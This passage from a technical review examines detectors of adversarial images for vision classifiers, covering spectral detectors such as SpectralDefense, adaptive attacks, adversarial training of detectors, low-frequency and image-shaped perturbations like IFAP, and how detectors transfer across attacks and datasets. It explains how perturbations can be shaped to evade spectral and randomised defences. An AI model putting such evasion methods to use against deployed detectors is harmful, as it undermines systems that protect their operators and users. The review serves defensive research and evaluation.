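He did this for 14 published detectors and compared each with the best classifier then available at half the budget. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any that existed. The Mahalanobis detector, against which Harder and colleagues compared SpectralDefense, implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Another detector reportedly performed well on handwritten digits under a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

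The same calculation can be applied to spectral detection. Against AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the input-image detector of Lorenz and colleagues caught every adversarial image and flagged about 4% of clean ones. Suppose the classifier mislabels another 5% of clean images. If the detector did equally well against every attack within the budget, the bound would be 91%, which implies a classifier with 91% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data in 2021 reached about 79%. Lorenz and colleagues never claimed that their result would hold against every attack, and the reduction is a reason to doubt that it would.

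A detector can pass this check and still be weak. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, with an implied accuracy of 66%, below the record of 79%, but adaptive attacks had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The figures for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each image, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. A detector may therefore about double the perturbation size that a system can withstand. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than the near-perfect rates that developers report against fixed attacks would imply.

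### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

If a detector fails because its training examples came from attackers who did not know about it, its developers can train it on adaptive attacks instead. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, do this with a method called RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and applies adversarial training to the detector, which is also an image network. In each round, orthogonal projected gradient descent produces images designed to fool both networks, and the detector then trains on a batch that is half clean and half attacked.

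The tests covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Before the extra training, the detectors had a perfect AUC against ordinary PGD. Against the orthogonal attack, their average AUC was 13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two datasets, where they rated practically every attacked image as cleaner than every clean one. After training, the average AUC was at least 98% on all three datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack's average success rate fell from 84–98% to 1% or less.

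These are the best results any detector has shown against this attack, but there are signs that the attack had stopped working properly:

- In a comparison with other detectors, RADAR resisted 99.2% of attacks at ε = 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a competent attack cannot do worse with it.
- On ImageNet, one of the detectors had an AUC of 95% against ordinary PGD but 100% against the orthogonal attack. An attacker who knew about the detector did worse than one who ignored it.
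- The attack moved each pixel value by 0.03 per step, about half the entire budget, which leaves little room to refine a perturbation.

Tramèr's reduction also gives reason for doubt. For the ResNet-50 detector on CIFAR-10, the reported rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 88% at 16/255, and hence the existence of a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. The 2021 record was 79% at only 4/255. Lapid and colleagues observe that after training, the attack's loss levels off at a high value within a few steps, and they take this as evidence of robustness. It could equally mean that the gradients no longer help the attack find adversarial examples, in which case a tester should try other step sizes, random restarts and attacks that need no gradients. Until someone does so, RADAR is good evidence that training can defeat one version of one attack, but weak evidence that it defeats informed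 attackers in general.

The results for ContraNet, a 2022 detector in the same comparison, look more believable. ContraNet generates a new image from the predicted label and compares it with the input. It resisted 93.7% of orthogonal attacks at ε = 0.01 and 89.8% at 8/255, so the larger perturbations did help the attacker. Allowing for 5% false positives and 5% errors on clean images, the second figure implies a classifier with about 80% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255, roughly equal to the record. Lapid and colleagues say that ContraNet's generator requires a lot of computation and that the detector has some difficulty telling similar classes apart.

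An earlier attempt at this kind of training failed. Hosseini and colleagues built a small detector network that, like *The Odds are Odd*, used the model's raw scores with and without added noise. They attacked it, retrained it on the successful attacks, and repeated this 25 times. At a 5% false positive rate, the final detector caught 83.1% of images from the attack that imitates clean scores, but only 2.9% from a new attack aimed at the detector. Its input was ten raw scores from each version of the image, whereas RADAR's detectors take every pixel as input, so they wouldn't necessarily fail too. Still, the result shows that a detector can keep improving against earlier attacks without getting any harder to fool with a new one.

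### Randomness, cost and combined defences

Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation the most promising of the ideas they tested. When parts of the network switch off at random, the attacker cannot know which version will judge the image and has to fool nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, this made the necessary perturbation about five times larger, and they called it the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. But the larger perturbations were still invisible. The noise test in *The Odds are Odd* was also random, and the attackers dealt with that by averaging the gradient over many draws:

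average gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L(x + δᵢ), with a fresh noise sample δᵢ in each term

This multiplies the computation needed for each step of the attack by n. The defender also has to do extra computation for every image, attacked or not. The version of that detector with ten noise sources ran the model thousands of times per image.

Defenders can also argue that a detector is worthwhile if it only makes attacks slower or harder to design. The computation required has not been much of a deterrent so far. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the three CIFAR-10 detectors in a few minutes each on a single graphics processor, and the ImageNet detector in a few hours. The greater obstacle is probably expertise, since someone has to study the defence and find a loss that works, but once someone publishes the attack, others need much less expertise to use it.

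A more substantial reply is to combine a detector with a robust model, so that an attacker who evades one still has to beat the other. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* for visible patterns, such as a printed patch or shirt that hides its wearer from a system that looks for people. They use wavelets to find regions with unusually strong detail, blur them, and pass the image to an adversarially trained model. An attacker can escape the wavelet filter by making the pattern fainter, but the model was trained against faint patterns. Against attacks they designed for this defence, their system beat earlier ones by more than 21% in average precision, a standard score for finding objects.

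A similar combination might be possible for small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues note that the attack on *The Odds are Odd* would probably fail against an adversarially trained model, because it is hard to make such a model's raw scores match those of an image from another class. They leave open whether a better attack exists.

### SpectralDefense itself

Harder and colleagues named adaptive attacks as an open question at the end of the paper that introduced SpectralDefense, and no later study appears to have answered it. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (September 2026) applied SpectralDefense's input-image detectors to a new threat, in which an attacker tampers with an image-enlarging network so that its output fools a classifier. The magnitude-based detector reached AUCs of 95% to 98% when they trained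 and tested it on the same type of network. They did not test an attacker who tries to keep the spectrum normal.

The closest recent evidence comes from deepfake detection. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) presents SpInShield, a video detector designed to withstand tampering with the spectrum. In its developers' test, its score fell from 93.3% to 66.01% against an attacker with full access who optimised a separate change to the spectrum of each video. The task is different, but the attack adjusts spectral magnitudes directly, as an attacker on SpectralDefense would have to do.

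The input-image version would probably fail against such an attack, because its gradient is simple to compute and detectors based on wavelets and pixel differences have already failed. The feature-map version is harder to predict. Gradients pass through it just as well, but the attacker would have to control the spectra of several layers while also changing the model's answer. These two goals may conflict more often, and nobody has measured how much larger a perturbation would have to be to satisfy both.

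## Whether the spectral trace belongs to adversarial perturbations or to particular attacks

On CIFAR-10, the input-image version of SpectralDefense detects PGD almost perfectly but DeepFool barely better than chance, although both attacks fool the network. One explanation is that every perturbation that fools a model has an unusual spectrum, but the trace of a small perturbation is too faint to measure. Another is that the trace comes from how common attacks work, mainly because they use the whole perturbation budget and take the sign of the gradient in their update step.

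For an image x, a classifier C and a budget ε, let S be the set of all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). If the spectral trace is intrinsic to adversarial perturbations, every δ in S gives x + δ a spectrum that clean images rarely have. A detection rate measured on PGD covers only the members of S that PGD finds. A practical method of finding members with ordinary spectra would show that the trace is not intrinsic. The detector would still help the defender if those perturbations had to be larger or were easier for people to see.

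### What the sign step contributes

Because FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, its perturbation has about as much total power as an L∞ budget allows. The sign in the update step, which BIM and PGD share, also turns gradual changes into abrupt ones. If the gradient along a row of pixels is a single smooth wave, cos u, its sign is a square wave:

sign(cos u) = (4/π) · ( cos u − cos(3u)/3 + cos(5u)/5 − … )

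The original wave accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the square wave's power. The other 19% is in waves at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of its frequency, which were absent from the gradient.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, encountered this leak when they tried to confine attacks to chosen frequencies. Their L∞ perturbations spread into higher frequencies, but their L2 perturbations did not, because an L2 step rescales the gradient without taking its sign. The sign step cannot explain everything, however, because they found the same differences between datasets when they repeated their main measurement with an L2 attack.

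### Where a perturbation's energy lies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 test images, subtracted each clean image from its perturbed copy and averaged the magnitude spectra of the differences. For a normally trained network, the energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies. Such perturbations are high-frequency only relative to photographs, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had a spectrum similar to that of the images, with most of the energy at low frequencies.

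The likely reason is that ordinary networks use both coarse and fine information. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on heavily filtered images and got over 50% accuracy from fine detail that people can hardly see, and over 30% from images that looked like blobs of colour. They also added single waves to clean CIFAR-10 images, and the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. This experiment does not show how an attacker could evade a spectral detector, which would very easily find a single wave because all its energy falls on one pair of coefficients. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of perturbations "will ultimately depend on how the adversary constructs the perturbation", and blame this for many false claims about detection.

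Maiya and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG compression also uses, and ordered its frequencies from 0 (coarsest) to 63 (finest). To restrict an attack to some of them, they transformed the gradient, set the other frequencies to zero and transformed it back:

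step = α · sign( D⁻¹( M · D(∇ₓJ) ) )

Here D is the DCT, and M is a mask that is 1 for the permitted frequencies and 0 for the rest. The attacks on ResNet-18 networks had budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets.

On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks damaged the ordinary network most, and low-frequency attacks damaged the adversarially trained one most. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the trend across frequencies was the same for both kinds of training, and the networks responded mostly to low and middle frequencies even without adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues saw similar patterns with VGG-16 and with shrunken images, so they attribute the difference to the dataset. Consistent with this, in a separate experiment, removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

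Part of their evidence is indirect because they averaged the spectra of gradients rather than perturbations. They argue that the two are proportional, but this may not hold after several steps that each take the sign of the gradient. The experiments with the restricted attacks are better evidence because they measure the damage directly.

An experiment in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) gives stronger evidence that the dataset affects the frequencies of the perturbations, because it changed only the data. It reversed the frequencies of the CIFAR-10 images, so that coarse shading became fine detail, and trained a network adversarially on the reversed images. The perturbations computed during training moved from low frequencies to high ones.

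Later work showed that the model matters as well. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the Fourier transform of a model's gradient with respect to its input and found that the model's sensitivity to different frequencies depended on its architecture and training method as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found the same dependence in perturbations, which shifted to lower frequencies when the model relied more on coarse information. It also found that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, which qualifies the description of CIFAR-10 as a high-frequency dataset. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) and *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition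 System* (2022) found the same low-frequency pattern with adversarial training that Yin and colleagues had seen, the first on CIFAR-10 and the second on ImageNet.

Some recent results still point to high frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered images and found that the accuracy gap between clean and perturbed images widened as more high frequencies were let through, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* found that damage to both magnitude and phase tends to grow with frequency. However, even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would produce this result if damage is measured relative to the image's own energy. The filtering study used widely adopted attacks, and its finding may not hold for others.

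High-frequency energy is not specific to attacks either. Reid and colleagues point out that an image-enlarging network adds fine detail to every image by design, so a detector placed after it has to distinguish genuine detail from detail caused by an attack.

All this shows that the trace has no fixed place in the spectrum, but every adversarial perturbation could still leave one at some frequency. In Lorenz's thesis, the spectral detector missed only one in 300 AutoAttack images computed against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where low-frequency perturbations are expected. To refute the claim that the trace is intrinsic to adversarial perturbations, an attack has to leave no measurable trace at any frequency.

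### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how much an attacker loses by avoiding high frequencies. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs and let it change only the lowest DCT frequencies, horizontally and vertically. The typical change in the table is the square root of the mean squared error reported in the paper, in units of 1/255.

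| Frequencies kept in each direction | Values the attacker can adjust | Typical change | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 150,528 | 1.3 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

With only one frequency in 64 available, the attack still succeeded every time, with a perturbation 1.6 times as large. A linear model shows how surprising this is. As in DeepFool's linear case, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. If the attacker may use only the low-frequency part of the weights, w_low, the length is |f(x)|/‖w_low‖, so the restriction multiplies it by

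‖w‖ / ‖w_low‖

If the model were equally sensitive to every frequency, w_low would have 1/64 of the squared length of w, and the perturbation would have to be eight times as large. A factor of 1.6 implies that w_low has about 40% of the squared length. Real networks are not linear, so this estimate is rough, but it is consistent with Maiya and colleagues' finding that ImageNet models are especially sensitive to coarse changes.

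Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether attacks benefit from low frequencies specifically or from any smaller search space. They ran a version of BIM that averages gradients over successive steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They restricted the attack to the same number of low, middle, high or random frequencies, and low frequencies worked best throughout.

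They also computed perturbations on one group of models and tested them on others. The targets were the ordinary classifier NasNet, an adversarially trained classifier, and four top defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence cleans or distorts the image before passing it to the adversarially trained classifier. The table gives success rates after ten steps, with the low-frequency attack limited to 18% of the frequencies.

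| Perturbations computed on | Target | All frequencies | Low frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three ordinary models | NasNet | 70% | 65% |
| Three ordinary models | Adversarially trained model | 18% | 46% |
| Three ordinary models | Four defences | 20–24% | 43–48% |
| Three adversarially trained models | NasNet | 19% | 62% |
| Three adversarially trained models | Adversarially trained model | 13% | 60% |
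| Three adversarially trained models | Four defences | 5.8–18% | 54–60% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences had relied on perturbations being high-frequency. Against an ordinary network whose gradients the attacker can compute, however, restricting the attack to low frequencies only reduced its success rate. The same happened on CIFAR-10, even against an adversarially trained model. Images in that dataset are 32 pixels wide, which leaves an attacker few low frequencies to combine. The model mislabelled 12.9% of clean images. Under attack at 8/255, it mislabelled 54.6% when the attacker used all 32 frequencies in each direction, 46.4% with the lowest 16, and 37.0% with the lowest eight.

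People may also notice smooth perturbations more easily. Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255, while unrestricted ones of the same size were not. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes low-frequency perturbations as easy to see even when small. But Guo and colleagues describe all of theirs as imperceptible, and Maiya and colleagues say the same of theirs on the larger datasets. Size probably explains much of the disagreement, since the typical change in Guo and colleagues' images was only 2/255 or 3/255, while Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255.

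None of these experiments included a spectral detector, and a low-frequency perturbation would not automatically escape one. In the earlier example of noise on an idealised photograph, noise of 8/255 made up 12% of the power at radius 112, the edge of the spectrum. A perturbation of the same total power, confined to the lowest 1/8 of frequencies in each direction, also makes up 12% of the power at its new edge, radius 14. The share at the edge is the same for any cut-off, because halving the cut-off quadruples both the perturbation's power per frequency and the image's power at the edge.

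Low-frequency attacks leave a trace that is harder to measure. A ring at radius 14 has only about 90 coefficients, against 700 at radius 112, so the detector's estimate of the power at the smaller radius is nearly three times as noisy. Clean photographs also differ a great deal in their coarse structure. A detector fitted to low-frequency attacks might still find the trace.

### The dispute over RobustBench and AutoAttack

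In 2021 the leading models on RobustBench had about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues criticised this setting as unrealistically strong and proposed judging attacks instead by their success rate under detection (ASRD), the share of images on which an attack both fools the model and evades the detector. This measure reverses the usual ranking of attacks. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with the feature-map detector, AutoAttack scored 0.3%, Carlini-Wagner 41% and DeepFool 47%. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 128 pixels, the scores were 0.3%, 53% and 47%.

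Lorenz and colleagues' results can be read as favorable to the detector, which is simple yet catches nearly every image from an attack that the field treats as the standard test. On this reading, attackers who use a budget of 8/255 can be detected, and a ranking that ignores detection underrates systems that include a detector.

The results may also mean that the benchmark's perturbations are unusually easy to detect. All the networks in these experiments were undefended, and perturbations much smaller than 8/255 can fool them, so an attacker would have no reason to use the full 8/255. On ImageNet, AutoAttack still worked at 1/255, where the input-image detector was no better than chance. On the 128-pixel photographs, the feature-map detector caught 93% of the images perturbed at 1/255, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged about 38% of clean ones.

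The second reading fits the evidence better, but it does not make the benchmark unsuitable. RobustBench ranks defended models, which are much harder to fool, and its budget limits all possible attacks. A model's score estimates how often it would withstand the worst attack within that budget. The four attacks in AutoAttack are easy to detect, but this would undermine the estimate only if every successful perturbation within the budget were also easy to detect, as the claim that the trace is intrinsic to adversarial perturbations implies. The input-image detector did little better than chance on FAB alone, one of the four attacks, which is evidence against that claim.

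ASRD is also a flawed replacement because it ignores false positives. A detector that flagged every image would reduce every attack's ASRD to zero. In one test on 32-pixel ImageNet images, a logistic regression missed only 0.3% of DeepFool images, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged almost every clean image. The paper gives no ASRD for that case.

### Matching the image's own spectrum

An attacker can hide from a spectral detector better by shaping the perturbation's spectrum like the image's own than by using low frequencies. The perturbation is then strongest at the frequencies where the image is strongest. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University in Japan published such a method, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), in *IEEE Access* in December 2025.

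According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP first computes a perturbation from the model's gradients and then shapes it in the DCT domain. Earlier frequency-aware attacks applied a fixed mask, such as "the lowest eighth", to every image. IFAP instead derives an envelope from the spectrum of the image it is attacking. In general form, a constraint of this kind is

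|D(δ)(f)| ≤ c · E(f) for every frequency f

where E is a smoothed version of the image's own spectrum and c sets the strength. A photograph of gravel has a high envelope at fine frequencies and leaves room for a fine-grained perturbation there, while a photograph of fog does not.

The next table applies the idea to the idealised photograph, using three perturbations of equal total power. Each column gives a perturbation's share of the power at a given radius.

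| Radius | Spread evenly | Lowest 1/8 only | Shaped like the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 14 | 0.2% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 112 | 12% | 0% | 1.6% |

The shaped perturbation raises the power at every frequency by the same small proportion, as increasing the contrast by just under 1% would. Clean photographs differ in contrast by far more than that, so a detector that uses only magnitudes would have almost no way to detect the perturbation.

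Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabrics. The university reports that the perturbed images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing attacks, that they fooled a wide range of architectures, and that the perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better. Its account gives no success rates or perturbation budgets, so it does not show how much the envelope weakens the attack. It says the work was motivated in part by evading filters that detect unusual frequencies, but reports no test against such a filter or any other detector. Surviving JPEG compression and blurring, which are used to remove perturbations, does not prove that a perturbation escapes detection.

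The evidence that the spectra match comes from a new measure called Frequency Cosine Similarity, which compares the shape of the perturbation's spectrum with the image's. If it is an ordinary cosine similarity between magnitudes a and b,

similarity = Σ a(f) · b(f) / ( ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ )

then the strong low frequencies dominate it. For the idealised photograph, even a perfectly flat perturbation scores 0.61. One that follows the image up to radius 56 but is twice as strong beyond it scores 0.95, although its excess lies in exactly the region where spectral detectors find ordinary attacks. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of evasion.

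Other 2026 papers also adapt perturbations in the frequency domain, but for different purposes. *Adaptive frequency interference* (Mi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator network to produce perturbations that transfer between models, because repeated searches against a single model tend to fit that model too closely. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency and high-frequency PGD work about equally well on vision-language models. No published study appears to have run IFAP or a similar attack against SpectralDefense.

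### Traces that remain and strength that is lost

Shaping costs the attacker some strength, and the linear model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the model is equally sensitive to every frequency. A perturbation shaped like the idealised photograph then has 61% of the effect of the best perturbation of the same L2 size. An L∞ budget adds a further cost. FGSM can move every pixel by the full ε, but a sum of many waves has occasional peaks about four times its typical value, so its typical value can be only about ε/4. The attacker could clip the peaks, but that would create sharp edges and bring back some of the high frequencies. FGSM itself gets only about 80% of the best possible effect for its L2 size, because it ignores how large each gradient value is. At the same ε, the shaped perturbation therefore has about

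0.61 × 0.25 / 0.80 ≈ 0.19

or a fifth of FGSM's effect. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 would be left with the equivalent of roughly 1.6/255.

That strength is enough against an undefended ImageNet network, where AutoAttack succeeds at 0.5/255. The attacker would succeed less often on CIFAR-10, because AutoAttack's success rate there falls steeply below 2/255. An adversarially trained model would probably resist most perturbations of that strength, although its greater sensitivity to coarse changes would favour the shaped attack. Spectral detection may therefore be most useful in front of a robust model, where the attacker needs stronger perturbations to succeed.

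Steganalysis features would probably not make up for the loss of the spectral trace. Subtracting neighbouring pixels multiplies the power of a wave that completes r cycles across N pixels by

4 · sin²(πr/N)

This is 4 for the finest wave but 0.15 for a wave of 14 cycles across 224 pixels. About 58% of the shaped perturbation's power lies at or below that frequency. The features would capture little of that power, and the rest would be in proportion to the image's own fine detail.

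The same arithmetic limits the attacker when the model under attack relies mostly on fine detail, because the attacker has to disturb the information the model uses. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), blurring the perturbation to keep it at low frequencies worked against fake-image recognisers that examine the spectrum, but it never fooled those that begin with steganalysis filters.

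A trace is most likely to survive in the feature maps, because a perturbation of any shape has to change the network's internal values. On 128-pixel ImageNet photographs at 2/255, Lorenz and colleagues' input-image detector was close to chance, while their feature-map detector missed 1% of perturbed images and flagged about 21% of clean ones. A perturbation that barely shows in the image's spectrum can therefore still be easy to detect inside the network. But the same detector was at chance on DeepFool, which fooled the network every time without any spectral shaping. An attack on an undefended network with many classes can thus succeed without leaving a trace that any version of this detector can measure.

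## Whether detectors calibrated on known attacks catch new ones

If the spectral trace depends on the attack, a detector's error rates depend on the images used to calibrate it. Attackers may later switch to a method or perturbation budget absent from those images, even without trying to evade the detector. This mostly affects how many perturbed images the detector misses. Clean images also change as users buy new cameras and websites change how they compress uploads, which mostly affects the number of false alarms.

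### Two ways to calibrate

One way is to train a classifier on pairs of clean and attacked images, as in SpectralDefense, which has a separate detector for each attack. If z is the list of features that the detector measures, the best possible classifier flags an image when

p(z | attacked) / p(z | clean) > τ

where τ is the threshold. The other way uses clean images alone. The designer chooses a score s that should be high for tampered images, then sets τ so that only a chosen share α of clean images exceeds it:

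P( s(z) > τ | clean ) = α

The edge-consistency detector works this way, except that it flags low scores.

Training on pairs assumes that future attacks will change the features in much the same way as the known ones. Suppose a known attack shifts two features, z₁ and z₂, by (2, 1) on average, and the features vary independently and with equal variance among clean images. The classifier learns to score images by 2z₁ + z₂. A new attack that shifts the features by (−1, 2) leaves the average score unchanged, so the detector does no better than chance. An attack that shifts them by (−2, 0) lowers the average score, so the detector tends to rate attacked images as less likely to be attacked than clean ones.

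Setting a detector's threshold using only clean images requires no assumption about the direction in which an attack shifts the features, but the detector is usually less sensitive than one built for a known direction. For example, consider an attack that shifts 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, by a total distance of 3. At a 5% false positive rate, a classifier built for the direction of that shift catches 91% of attacked images. A detector that sums the squares of all 100 features can respond to a shift in any direction, but catches only about 16%. The designer can do better by choosing a score that attacks tend to disturb, but this requires guessing what future attacks will be like.

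In practice, the two methods overlap. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) describes a "Clean-Only" detector but sets its thresholds with FGSM images. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) trains a detector network on one dataset, then adapts it to another by moving the threshold to the 95th percentile of scores for 200 clean images. Both methods assume that future clean images will resemble those used for calibration.

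### Images left out of the test

Harder and colleagues attacked only images that their network classified correctly, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. The network was right on 83.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 72.1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so the false positive rates don't cover the 17% and 28% that it misclassified. Lorenz used the same filter on clean images.

Filtering out images that the network already gets wrong makes sense when measuring an attack, because they need no perturbation. But a detector in use receives those images too. They are often blurred, oddly lit or close to a decision boundary, and their feature maps may resemble those of attacked images. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the correctly classified clean images and 20% of the misclassified ones (invented figures), its false positive rate over all clean images would be 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and 9.2% on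 CIFAR-100.

Leaving out failed attacks matters less, because they do no direct harm. But FGSM failed on 24% of the CIFAR-100 images, and an operator who wants to know when the system is under attack would want the detector to flag those attempts too.

### Changing the attack

*NeuroTrace* (2026), which proposes a detector based on a network's internal activity, distinguishes between testing a detector on the one attack used in training, on one of several attacks used in training, and on an attack left out of training. Only the third shows whether the detector generalises to new attacks.

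Harder and colleagues ran this last kind of test on CIFAR-10, within two groups of similar attacks. The table gives some of the AUCs as percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Input magnitudes | Feature-map magnitudes | Feature-map phases | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | BIM | 97.3 | 97.5 | 89.6 | 100 |
| BIM | FGSM | 99.8 | 100 | 87.7 | 20.0 |
| BIM | PGD | 97.9 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
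| DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | 55.3 | 76.9 | 90.1 | 84.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | 59.3 | 33.1 | 90.9 | 84.5 |

The input-image detector performs almost as well when the attack changes from one fixed-budget method to another, probably because all three use the same sign step. Two entries are well below 50%, which means the detector usually ranked an attacked image as cleaner than a clean one, as in the example with opposite shifts. Harder and colleagues did not test transfer between the groups, so their results do not show whether a detector trained on PGD would catch DeepFool.

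Lorenz trained input-image detectors on BIM or PGD and tested them on AutoAttack. The detectors missed none of the perturbed images on CIFAR-10, about 10% on 32-pixel ImageNet, and 20% to 23% on celebrity photographs of the same size. Detectors trained on AutoAttack itself did about as well, so the change of attack made very little difference. But AutoAttack's images mostly come from a version of PGD, so this is another test within the same family of attacks.

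*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider test, using a detector that breaks an image down into Krawtchouk polynomials, which oscillate like waves but are concentrated around a chosen place. The detector adds up the coefficients in each frequency band and passes the totals to a support vector machine. On handwritten digits, detectors trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD caught nearly every image from the other two. They caught 77% to 85% of images from FAB, the minimal-norm attack in AutoAttack, and 77% to 79% from Square Attack. The published precision implies that they wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean digits.

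That is a much better result on FAB than SpectralDefense achieved on CIFAR-10, but digits are an easy case because of their black borders. Detection of Square Attack stayed between 77% and 79% whichever of five other attacks Wang and colleagues used for training. This suggests that some Square Attack images are hard to detect whatever the training data. They also observed that detectors trained on the more complex attacks usually transferred better to the simple ones. *ML-LOO* (2019) similarly reports that detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner also caught attacks that use a different distance measure or no gradients.

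Training on a simple attack can work too. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) trained detectors on a one-step gradient attack alone. The paper's own detector caught more than 90% of successful attacks in most tests, with fewer than 10% false positives, while another detector caught only attacks similar to the training attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), detectors trained on FGSM or PGD transferred perfectly to the other attacks. Medical scans of the same type look much alike, which probably makes any perturbation easier to detect.

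### Changing the budget, dataset or model

Lorenz also trained input-image detectors on AutoAttack at 8/255 and tested them at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, the random forest missed 89% of perturbed images, compared with 26% for one trained at 1/255. The AUC fell much less, from 75% to 67%, so most of the extra misses came from the threshold. Training at 8/255 sets the threshold between the scores of clean and strongly perturbed images, and a perturbation one eighth as large rarely moves an image's score past it. Across seven combinations of dataset and image size, these detectors missed 64% to 92% of the weaker perturbations. The feature-map detectors missed fewer, between 4% and 34% on ImageNet at three sizes.

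A change of dataset can hide its damage in the false positives. Lorenz trained a logistic regression on CIFAR-10 and tested it on celebrity photographs attacked with AutoAttack. It missed none of them, and the thesis takes low miss rates like this as a sign of high transferability. But the AUC was only 55.7%. If no attacked image scores below the threshold, every clean image below it ranks correctly against every attacked one, so

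AUC ≥ 1 − FPR

The detector must therefore have flagged at least 44% of clean photographs. If the scores above the threshold were no better than random, it would have flagged 89% of them.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same problem more directly. They used a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, which is easier to learn than one computed for each image. A detector trained on ImageNet worked almost perfectly on three collections of face photographs. A detector trained on one of those collections, Multi-PIE, caught 99.9% of attacked ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy of 58.8% implies that it also flagged 82% of clean ones. For detectors trained on the other two face collections, the implied false positive rates were 35% and 45%. ImageNet contains textures such as fur, grass and gravel, which a detector trained only on faces can easily mistake for an attack.

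Changing the attacked model reduced accuracy less. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on perturbations computed for VGG-16 and tested them on perturbations computed for two other networks, again using faces. Accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 99.9%. All three networks had standard training. Perturbations against adversarially trained networks would be harder to detect because more of their energy is at low frequencies.

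### FeatureLens

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) makes the most ambitious recent claim of generalisation. Its detector reduces each image to 51 numbers and uses no information from the model under attack.

Nine of the numbers describe the Fourier magnitude spectrum. Three are the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands, and two measure how concentrated and how strong the high band is. The other four are the spectrum's entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast. Entropy, in its usual form, is

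H = −Σ q(l, k) · log q(l, k)

where q(l, k) is each wave's share of the total. It is low if a few waves dominate and high if the energy is spread evenly, so faint noise should raise it.

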